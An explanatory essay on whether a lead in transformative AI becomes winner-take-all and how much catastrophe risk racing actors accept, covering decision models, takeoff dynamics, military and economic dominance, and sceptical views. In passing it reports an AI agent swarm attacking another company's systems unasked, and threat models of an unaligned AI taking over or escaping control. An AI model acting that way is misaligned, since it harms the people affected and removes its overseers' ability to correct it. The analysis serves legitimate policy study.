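# First-mover advantage in transformative AI: whether the winner takes all, and how much alignment risk actors accept to win

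## What winning an AI race could mean, and how the prize enters the decision

A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from arriving first rather than from being better in the long run. The idea is especially important in artificial intelligence because some people expect that the first company or country to build sufficiently powerful systems will gain power over everyone else, and an overlapping group expects such systems to be very hard to control. This raises two linked questions: whether a lead of months could turn into lasting dominance, and how large a chance of catastrophe a rational company or government would accept to be first.

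Whether the winner of an AI race takes all and how much risk to accept to win were both in open dispute in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) asked AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, though neither endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). The day after the essay appeared, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Earlier that week, he had said that he had no concerns about extinction but worried about the "very bad position" the United States would be in if it failed to win (Mason, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026).

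The two sides disagree less about winning than about how dangerous it is to hurry. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that both want to keep China from catching up, and that Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) welcomed that autumn's White House accord, which called for outside evaluators, but still described a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. On the danger of hurrying, Trump said that the critics were raising things that "won't happen", while Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

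### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do this without outperforming people at everything. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, but American officials now use the word far more loosely. According to VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, a Vietnamese report, an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in texts without legal force. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also treats "SI" as another name for AI. When Trump calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has built AI that meets the stricter definition.

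A lead is how much sooner the front-runner reaches a given capability than the next actor. Trump put the American lead over China at about a year, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months. How much either lead matters depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A follower six months behind has nearly the same technology throughout a ten-year takeoff, but the leader may finish a six-month takeoff before that follower starts.

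An outcome is winner-take-all if the first to arrive gets nearly all the value and the second gets almost none. In the extreme case, the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom also coined "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A decisive strategic advantage does not guarantee a singleton, because an actor could have the means to dominate the world and decline to use them.

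Alignment risk is the chance that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and causes a catastrophe. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, contain or stop an AI system. Unintended goals do not always lead to such an outcome. For example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of the company Hugging Face without being asked to. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei gives the incident as one of his reasons for slowing down because he worries about a swarm with similar aims and much greater ability.

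### Three sizes of prize

"Whoever wins AI wins" leaves open what the winner gets. People who talk about an AI race have at least three different prizes in mind, and they often make the race for the smallest seem urgent by appealing to the stakes of the largest.

The smallest prize is a larger share of the market, and here second place still pays. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from the measurement platform Larridin, which found that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. A follower with such a model has customers, even if the leader keeps the hardest work.

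The middle prize is lasting economic or military superiority. The loser keeps its own government and army but is poorer or weaker for a long time and has to give way in disputes. Amodei has described a hopeful version in which democracies turn better AI into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991". Having the best models isn't enough to secure this advantage. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a gap of a few months makes little difference on the battlefield, since armed forces take years to absorb the technology.

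The largest prize is world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that the first actor with superintelligence could easily disarm its opponents and force every other AI programme to stop. It adds that it isn't clear the winning state would stay stable internally, a problem that talk of countries "winning" tends to hide. Altman's warning about too much power in the hands of one person or company, which Kumari also reports, raises the same concern. Most of a country's citizens could end up worse off even if their country won the race.

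### A rule for deciding whether to race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint on whether states could have a selfish reason to halt work on superintelligence. It values winning, losing and catastrophe on one scale, so the prize can be weighed against the risk. A safe win is worth 1. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (second place is just as good) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). Catastrophe is worth −C, so C measures how far catastrophe falls below getting nothing, in units of the value of a safe win.

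Roussel and colleagues let W depend on the technology and also on how hostile the winner is, how much of the benefit spills over to others, and how quickly winning turns into military advantage. A close ally of the winner could therefore face a small W even after the winner has gained the means to dominate the world.

Now take the starkest case. An actor is sure to win if it races and sure to lose if it does not. Its own project ends without catastrophe with probability s, its safety level, and the rival's project would do so with probability q. Racing is then worth

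s − (1 − s)C

and holding back is worth

q(1 − W) − (1 − q)C.

The first is larger than the second, and the actor should race, whenever

s > q(1 − W + C) / (1 + C).

If the rival is fairly careful (q = 0.95) and catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing (C = 0), an actor with W = 0.1 should race at any risk up to 14.5%. With W = 0.5, the limit is 52.5%. With W = 1, the actor should take any risk short of certain catastrophe, because losing the race would also leave it with nothing. If W stays at 1 but C rises to 9, the limit falls back to 14.5%.

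| Highest risk worth taking, q = 0.95 | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 9 | C = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0.1 | 14.5% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| W = 0.5 | 52.5% | 28.8% | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| W = 1 | any risk short of 100% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |

The figure of 14.5% turns up twice for a reason. A little algebra turns the rule into a ceiling on risk:

highest acceptable risk = (1 − q) + q × W / (1 + C).

The first term is the risk the actor would face from its rival anyway. The second is the extra risk that the prize justifies, and it depends only on the ratio of W to 1 + C. If the prize and 1 + C both grow tenfold, this extra risk stays the same. So to decide how much risk is worth taking, an actor needs to know how bad losing is compared with catastrophe, as well as whether the winner takes all.

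People who agree on every technical forecast can still disagree about how much risk to accept, because they differ on how bad losing is compared with extinction. With W = 1, zero is the position of a loser under a victor who keeps everything. Someone who thinks life under a hostile superpower is nearly as bad as extinction is in effect setting C close to 0, and the rule then permits enormous gambles. C will be very large for those who think a subjugated country can recover, since an extinct species cannot.

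Racing can be justified however large C is. As C grows, the ceiling falls towards 5%, the rival's own risk, but never below it. An actor that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should therefore still race if it is sure that it would be safer than the rival who would otherwise win, and any developer would find that comfortable to believe about itself. (Amodei explicitly denies that this is his strategy. He says his "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.) Distrust of the rival also raises the ceiling. At W = 1 and C = 9, lowering q from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 14.5% to 55%.

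Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races faces a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe. The surveys are weak support for a specific number, and they concern AI in general rather than one country's rushed project. At 15%, the choice is sensitive to the quantities in dispute. For example, with q = 0.95 and W = 1, an actor should race at C = 8 but hold back at C = 9.

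### What the rule leaves out

Racing improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, two equally capable states each win half the time if both hold back. A state that races alone, at 85% safety, raises its chance to about 82% when there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes, and to about 68% when that uncertainty doubles. At 82%, if the other side would have built safely, the prize justifies only about two-fifths of the extra risk that the simple rule allows, because the racer might have won without racing and might still lose.

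The rule also holds q fixed, but a rival that sees the other side hurry may cut its own precautions, attack, or offer a deal. The rule treats the race as a single decision with a single finish, whereas real developers can hold back this year and race next year, or use a long lead to make their systems safer and still come first. Roussel and colleagues list the one-shot setting among their model's limits, and add that a loser might build its own superintelligence, creating a second risk of disaster.

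The decision also depends on whose payoffs count. A state is made up of people with different interests, and a government that faces an election within four years may give little weight to a distant catastrophe. Because the winner gets the prize while everyone suffers the catastrophe, an actor that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than the rest of the world would.

### Two games

Once both sides can choose, each has to consider what the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. This makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily good.

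In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Promises of restraint don't help unless something enforces them, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

A trust dilemma has the same four combinations of choices but different incentives. Each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Which one the players reach depends on their beliefs about each other, so reassurance and inspection can be enough to achieve mutual restraint.

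The scale above shows how one game can become the other. Suppose that two equal sides face W = 1, that holding back is perfectly safe and racing carries the 15% risk, and that a side that races alone always wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. The payoffs to one side are then:

| Own choice and rival's choice | C = 0 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race while the rival holds back | 0.85 | 0.25 |
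| Hold back while the rival races | 0 | −0.6 |
| Both race | 0.425 | −0.175 |

When C = 0, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C = 4, racing is better only if the rival also races, which makes the game a trust dilemma. The game changes at a C of about 2.3, even though the prize stays the same and the loser still gets nothing. Roussel and colleagues describe the literature as split over which game states are in. On these numbers, a good part of that split could come from different views of how bad a catastrophe would be.

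Three positions on the race differ on these quantities. The first is that a small lead could become decisive, because AI that does AI research would widen the gap faster than anyone could close it. The second is that rivals will probably keep up or hold out, so coming second would mean losing much less than everything. The third is that racing for a decisive advantage is self-defeating, because it makes war and loss of control more likely for the winner as well as the loser.

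## The case that a small lead could become decisive

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom's answer depends on how the lead compares with the length of the takeoff. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which would easily be enough if the takeoff took only weeks.

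The harder cases are takeoffs that last somewhat longer than the lead, so that a second project may begin its own takeoff before the leader finishes. Bostrom thinks the leader can still come out decisively ahead, because progress speeds up along the way and a project that starts only just behind may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Grace lists other factors that affect the gap, including how fast ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead.

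The leader may also hold its rivals back. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's digest of the book, a superintelligent system might use its intelligence to stop other systems from challenging it. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines a decisive advantage as the ability to stop everyone else, unaided, from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own, combined with a plausible willingness to do so. This requires less than conquering territory, and a short lead could be enough, since the leader only has to stay ahead until it has stopped the others. Willingness matters because a weapon is useless to an actor that would never use it. A pathogen that killed 99% of humanity could give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but no democracy would use it.

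Grace points out that the world's AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because their many copies might work for different owners. She also distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it. Thousands of people might build a system that obeys only a few executives, or a government might take over the project once it sees what is coming.

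### How months become a gap in capability

Bostrom explains the speed of a takeoff with two quantities. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes a "crossover" point at which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall, and concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and does not accept it.

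*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a numerical example of the loop, in which a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. If this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would still fit into a year. The copies are nominally equivalent to a million researchers, so assuming only a tenfold speedup leaves plenty of room for slow experiments and scarce chips. At that speed, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

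In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how acceleration affects a lead. The model's capability index runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. For the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start, and computing power doubles every six months. The takeoff lasts 18 months, but the index reaches its halfway point only after about 15. A developer three months behind on the same path would therefore be only about halfway when the leader finished.

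Now suppose that a rival follows the same path exactly three months behind. When the leader finishes in month 18, the rival is where the leader was in month 15, which is only halfway. Gan's equations give the following values along the way:

| Month of the leader's takeoff | Leader's capability | Rival's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

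The rival is three months behind throughout, but the gap in capability grows about ninefold between month 6 and month 18.

These numbers are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the tenfold acceleration. At the halfway point of the index, AI makes research a little over three times as fast as it was at the start, so the leader's systems at the finish are about three times as productive at research as the rival's, rather than twice. Whether that is enough to defeat the rival depends on what else the systems can do.

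The example also makes the strong assumption that the rival stays three months behind. Computing power doubles every six months, so if the rival retraces the leader's path three months later, the leader has about 40% more computing power on any given date. If the rival instead started three months late but always had as much computing power as the leader, it would be at 0.71 when the leader finished and would finish about five weeks later. AI research by AI therefore makes each month of lead worth more, but in this model it does not add months to the lead. To keep its three-month lead, the leader needs more computing power than its rival, or has to keep its methods secret or otherwise obstruct the rival.

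The leader is most likely to lose control of its AI while pulling away from its rivals. In Gan's scenario, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

### From capability to military power

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits much of the idea's recent influence on AI policy to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Whoever had them a year or more before everyone else would face opponents with far less advanced weapons.

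Aschenbrenner's main evidence that such a gap is decisive is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his count, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technological advantage consisted of guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, rather than any mysterious superweapon.

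The comparison works only if military technology advances that fast. A century in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so an actor would need a lead of two to three years to get 20 to 30 years ahead. A six-month lead, roughly ChinaTalk's estimate for the United States over China, would put it five years ahead. For six months to amount to 20 years, military technology would have to advance at 40 times its normal pace. The coalition also beat Iraq with weapons it had already built and crews who knew how to use them, so a lead in designs alone would not have been enough. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would automate factories as well as laboratories, so the leader could also produce far more drones and interceptors than anyone else.

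He argues separately that a lead of only a few months could be decisive. He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. The leader might then use the first superintelligent systems to win before rebuilding its army, for example by hacking an opponent's forces and shutting them down. Factories and training would matter less, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether software could disable a military that knows the attack may be coming.

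The leader might need only technology that people already foresee. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that early superintelligence will reach the easier inventions first, meaning those that people already expect within 20 to 50 years. It adds that an actor bent on domination would have good reason to use the first method that worked, because waiting would give rivals time to catch up.

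Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps through a cyberweapon that destroyed critical infrastructure or through much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only the monopoly is fully winner-take-all, and it requires that opponents' nuclear forces can no longer retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could also make that retaliation impossible, so his strongest conclusion depends on how vulnerable submarines and missile launchers are, as well as on claims about AI.

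Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state using AI to do AI research could gain an advantage that lasts for years or even indefinitely if it progressed faster than its rivals, even without an explosive takeoff. They make this case as a warning, since they expect rivals to sabotage a state that tries to gain such an advantage.

The state benefits only if the AI obeys it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people started fully automated AI research at full speed with today's safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". The state's leaders would also have to control the project, not just host it. Aschenbrenner worries that with that control, a dictator could use obedient machines as soldiers and police and no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising.

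### From capability to economic dominance

A leader might also outgrow everyone else. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns into lasting economic dominance. AGI here means AI that can do any job a human can. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the leader's advantages compound, widening the gap faster than the follower can close it.

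The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely its economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity it has to run AI, and y is the gap in income per person. All four are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the blocs are equal. At first the leader gets an outside boost for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After this boost has faded, and in slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year by

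change in x = ax + βz

change in z = ρx + bz − (a penalty if z exceeds h)

change in h = μy + ch.

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes on its own. If a is negative, imitation and the spread of knowledge close the technology gap. At a = −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. If a is positive, the gap grows because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The other numbers link the gaps. The leader learns to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI spreads further through the economy (ρ), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). The penalty reflects the limit that hardware puts on how much AI anyone can run. When the leader reaches that limit, only the AI it can run counts towards learning.

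A temporary lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion.** The technology gap feeds itself (a > 0). Across the values that Sytsma tests, this alone is enough to make the gaps grow.
- **Development flywheel.** Hardware is plentiful, and β × ρ is greater than a × b. Each gap would close on its own, but deployment improves the technology, and the technology increases deployment, faster than the follower can catch up.
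- **Hardware reinvestment.** Hardware is scarce, and β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ). The leader turns its extra income into chips and data centres, which bring more learning and more income. (This is the condition when investment responds quickly, but the same loop can operate when it responds slowly.)

One of Sytsma's illustrations sets a and b at −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the flywheel's product is 0.81, far above the threshold of 0.04, and the leader pulls away. In another illustration, a and b are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product is 0.005, well below the threshold of 0.0625, and the blocs return to parity. In the model, an intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient for dominance but not necessary.

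Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges for 4,000 simulated runs. In half of the runs, investment responded quickly to higher productivity ("fast capital"), and in the other half it responded slowly. Sytsma recorded how often the system moved back towards parity and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the system was unstable but the income gap stayed below 100-fold.

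| Head start | Returns to parity, fast capital | Returns to parity, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

If a leader 100 times richer than the follower put 10% of its income into hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten. But "divergence" can also be mild. In the unstable runs where the gap stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

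In this model, the length of the head start has almost no effect on how often the gap eventually closes, because the equations make any lead grow if the feedback is strong enough and fade if it isn't. Whether a six-month lead could become permanent therefore depends more on the sign of a than on the lead's length. A longer head start does make an extreme gap within 20 years more likely.

The percentages are shares of simulated runs, not probabilities of dominance. Sytsma draws the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value means that the technology gap feeds itself, so about 62% of the runs assume this from the start. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reach a 100-fold gap. Based on the number of runs of each kind the draw should produce, nearly four in five runs with a self-feeding gap reach 100-fold, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. For someone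 who doubts that *a* could be positive, the model is therefore evidence that extreme dominance is fairly unlikely.

The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a questionable premise. Sytsma derives it by assuming that only the leader has automated AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up does not spread to the follower. If the follower automated its research a few months later, there would be less reason to expect a large positive *a* to last for 20 years.

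The economic route is slow. Even with an intelligence explosion, the runs that reach a 100-fold gap take about ten years on average. This gives the follower time to respond, but Sytsma finds that its responses may not help much. In one set of tests, the follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then adopts measures that slow the leader's research and limit its hardware. At medium strength, these measures prevent a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of cases with one. Acting earlier helps more. The model leaves out alliances and most other political reactions.

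Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer bloc could turn its wealth into political or military power. The model also assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators want, so the results apply only if the leader keeps control of its AGI. Because AI replaces human workers in the model, the gains go to whoever owns the AI. To share in them, ordinary citizens of the leading bloc would have to own part of the AI or receive a share from the government.

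### Why a gradual takeoff might be enough

The case for a quick victory has so far relied heavily on an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tries to make the case without one. He assumes, for the sake of argument, a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with continuous growth spread over many projects. He still puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

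Kokotajlo claims that, at several points in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He cites how quickly new warships and aircraft made old ones obsolete. He infers that if 30 years was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster. He says he is no historian and calls this an argument by analogy. The argument depends heavily on that analogy, because a project can be 30 years ahead in research without having 30 years' worth of better ships and aircraft.

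The usual objection is that a project could get that far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In a guest note to Grace's summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need to become about 100 times more productive.

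Kokotajlo replies that the leader doesn't have to out-innovate everyone, because it can use what others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Suppose a leader makes 10 discoveries a year and nine rivals make 9 each. If the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, the leader gains 91 discoveries a year and each rival gains 81. After five years, the leader is more than seven months ahead, although it made only 11% of the discoveries. If discoveries also speed up further research, as Kokotajlo expects, the gap grows faster.

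The outcome in this example depends on who shares with whom. If the nine rivals shared with one another and shut the leader out, they would gain 81 discoveries a year to its 10 and soon overtake it. Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few very able people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself count as a project and could gain the decisive advantage. This preserves his conclusion but changes what "winning" means, since a coalition of most of the world's countries would be very different from a single company with power over the rest of the world.

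The leader also has to keep its secrets and survive without selling them. Kokotajlo expects research to speed up much more than leaking and spying, which depend on people and institutions that will still work at human speed. He notes that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also expects investors or governments to support a leading project for about five years without demanding profits, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself and failed, but Kokotajlo thinks secrets are much easier to keep within an AI project than within a national economy.

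In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition. The front-runner is a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But he assumes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in that period, which makes six months worth 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster, which is in the upper half of his range. A full year's lead would reach it at 30 times. His argument therefore works better for a lead of a year or more than for one of a few months, unless the transition is very fast.

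Kokotajlo worries that an unaligned AI inside the leading project might take over the world. He isn't predicting that the leading company or country will do so. If the project kept its AI under control, he thinks it might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of using its power for conquest.

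## The case that rivals would keep up or hold out

A leader in Kokotajlo's scenario still has to turn its research into power over others who will resist. Sceptics expect rivals to copy the leader's work and new technology to reach factories and armies slowly. They also point out that weaker states may have nuclear weapons and that everyone else could unite against the leader.

Some sceptics doubt that AI could ever give one actor a decisive advantage, but many more doubt only that a lead of a few months would be enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the "theoretical" claim that some achievable AI would give a superpower this advantage from the "practical" claim that the United States could build it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz argues against the practical claim, partly because nobody knows what AI would need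 in order to improve itself repeatedly, or how far the improvement would go. Someone who agrees can still think AI extremely dangerous, since an AI could wreck civilisation without being able to give its owners the victory they wanted.

Leaks and slow factories only give rivals time, so they wouldn't stop a leader with a long enough lead. But nuclear weapons might protect a state no matter how far behind it fell.

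### Knowledge leaks

Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built small versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Competitors also hire each other's researchers.

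A rival can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, without the leader's consent. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented three Chinese companies collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also produce. Spies could take more, and Arbel and Tokson think that the networked data centres of private companies are easier targets than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

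To catch up, a rival sometimes only needs to learn that an idea works. OpenAI disclosed little about o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that giving a model more computing time to work on an answer improved results at scale. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies leak much less. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which rivals can't download. AI runs on those chips, so a follower can learn a new training method quickly and still lack the hardware to use it as widely as the leader.

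A leader that keeps its models and methods secret, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, closes several of these channels. Rivals have no outputs to distil, and they may not learn that a new method works. They could still spy on the leader or hire its staff. But a stolen model goes out of date, and to match the owner, the thief needs enough chips to run as many copies.

People who expect a decisive advantage can also reply, following Amadori and colleagues, that once AI does the research, any gap in capability can only grow, as it did in Gan's model. Leaks would have to speed up along with research to stop the gap from growing. A four-month lag like the one between o1 and R1 would be too long if the decisive stage lasted only three months.

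Arbel and Tokson respond that a lasting lead would require exponential returns from self-improving AI, while technologies usually bring diminishing returns. At present, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the resources used. They expect chips, industrial capacity and electricity to become the limits, and China is strong in industry and electricity. If progress slows near such limits, followers will catch up. It is harder to tell what the leader could do before then. Past leaks provide little evidence about this because people, rather than AI, did most of the research at the time.

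### Why many projects might advance together

In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a single AI project was unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let one AI improve itself far beyond everything else. Hanson thinks capable minds depend on a huge number of modest tools and pieces of knowledge, most of which any one project has to get from others. A project that cut itself off would have to reproduce the work of everyone it had stopped trading with. He therefore expects growth to speed up across a connected economy, with the best project only somewhat ahead of the rest.

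Paul Christiano gives a different reason to expect rivals to keep up in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which will already have changed a great deal. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. In a slow takeoff, rivals would enter the last stage with powerful AI of their own.

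Christiano allows that a one-year lead might be decisive in such a world, but he thinks getting one would be about as hard as getting aeroplanes 30 years before everyone else. Kokotajlo uses much the same comparison but thinks a secretive project might manage it, so they disagree mainly about how easily one project can get that far ahead.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that people in the early debate imagined hand-written programs that could rewrite themselves within hours. Large language models instead need long training runs, which makes a takeoff of months or years more likely and gives several projects time to start their own runs before the first run finishes.

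### Power comes slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, describe what they consider the median outcome, in which AI changes society about as gradually as earlier general technologies did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks their account into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage needs the one before it, but the early stages also need feedback from the later ones. This process can take a long time, and the development behind Waymo's self-driving cars goes back 20 years. A laboratory that kept its AI to itself would lose the feedback from later stages and make less progress as a result.

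In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the need to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators as "speed limits" on how quickly a capability has economic impact. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology adds that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. The delay between development and impact gives everyone else time to react.

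AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the strict speed limits. The speed limits look weakest inside an AI company, which can use its own model without waiting for customers or regulators. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that coding agents' crucial role in AI engineering may already be an early stage of AI improving itself. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers gave at least even odds that technological progress would become ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Even five years would give a follower six months behind time to do a great deal.

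Military power is subject to the same delays. *The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026) lists minerals, components, factories, energy and engineers among the requirements for fielding AI-driven drones, along with units that can carry the drones to the fighting and use them. AI might shorten many of these steps. Amadori and colleagues describe the hope that it would design better chips and help make them faster. But ordinary factories would first have to produce the automated ones that Aschenbrenner expects. These delays would not protect a country against a leader that could win by hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their essay.

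The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across many sectors, rather than by dominating a few leading industries (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). In an interview with The Wire China, he counts AI among these technologies because it keeps improving and has many uses, and he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading them.

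If Ding is right, a country could build the best model first and still fall behind one that used a slightly older model in every factory and hospital. But one country could still gain a large and lasting advantage by adopting AI much faster than everyone else.

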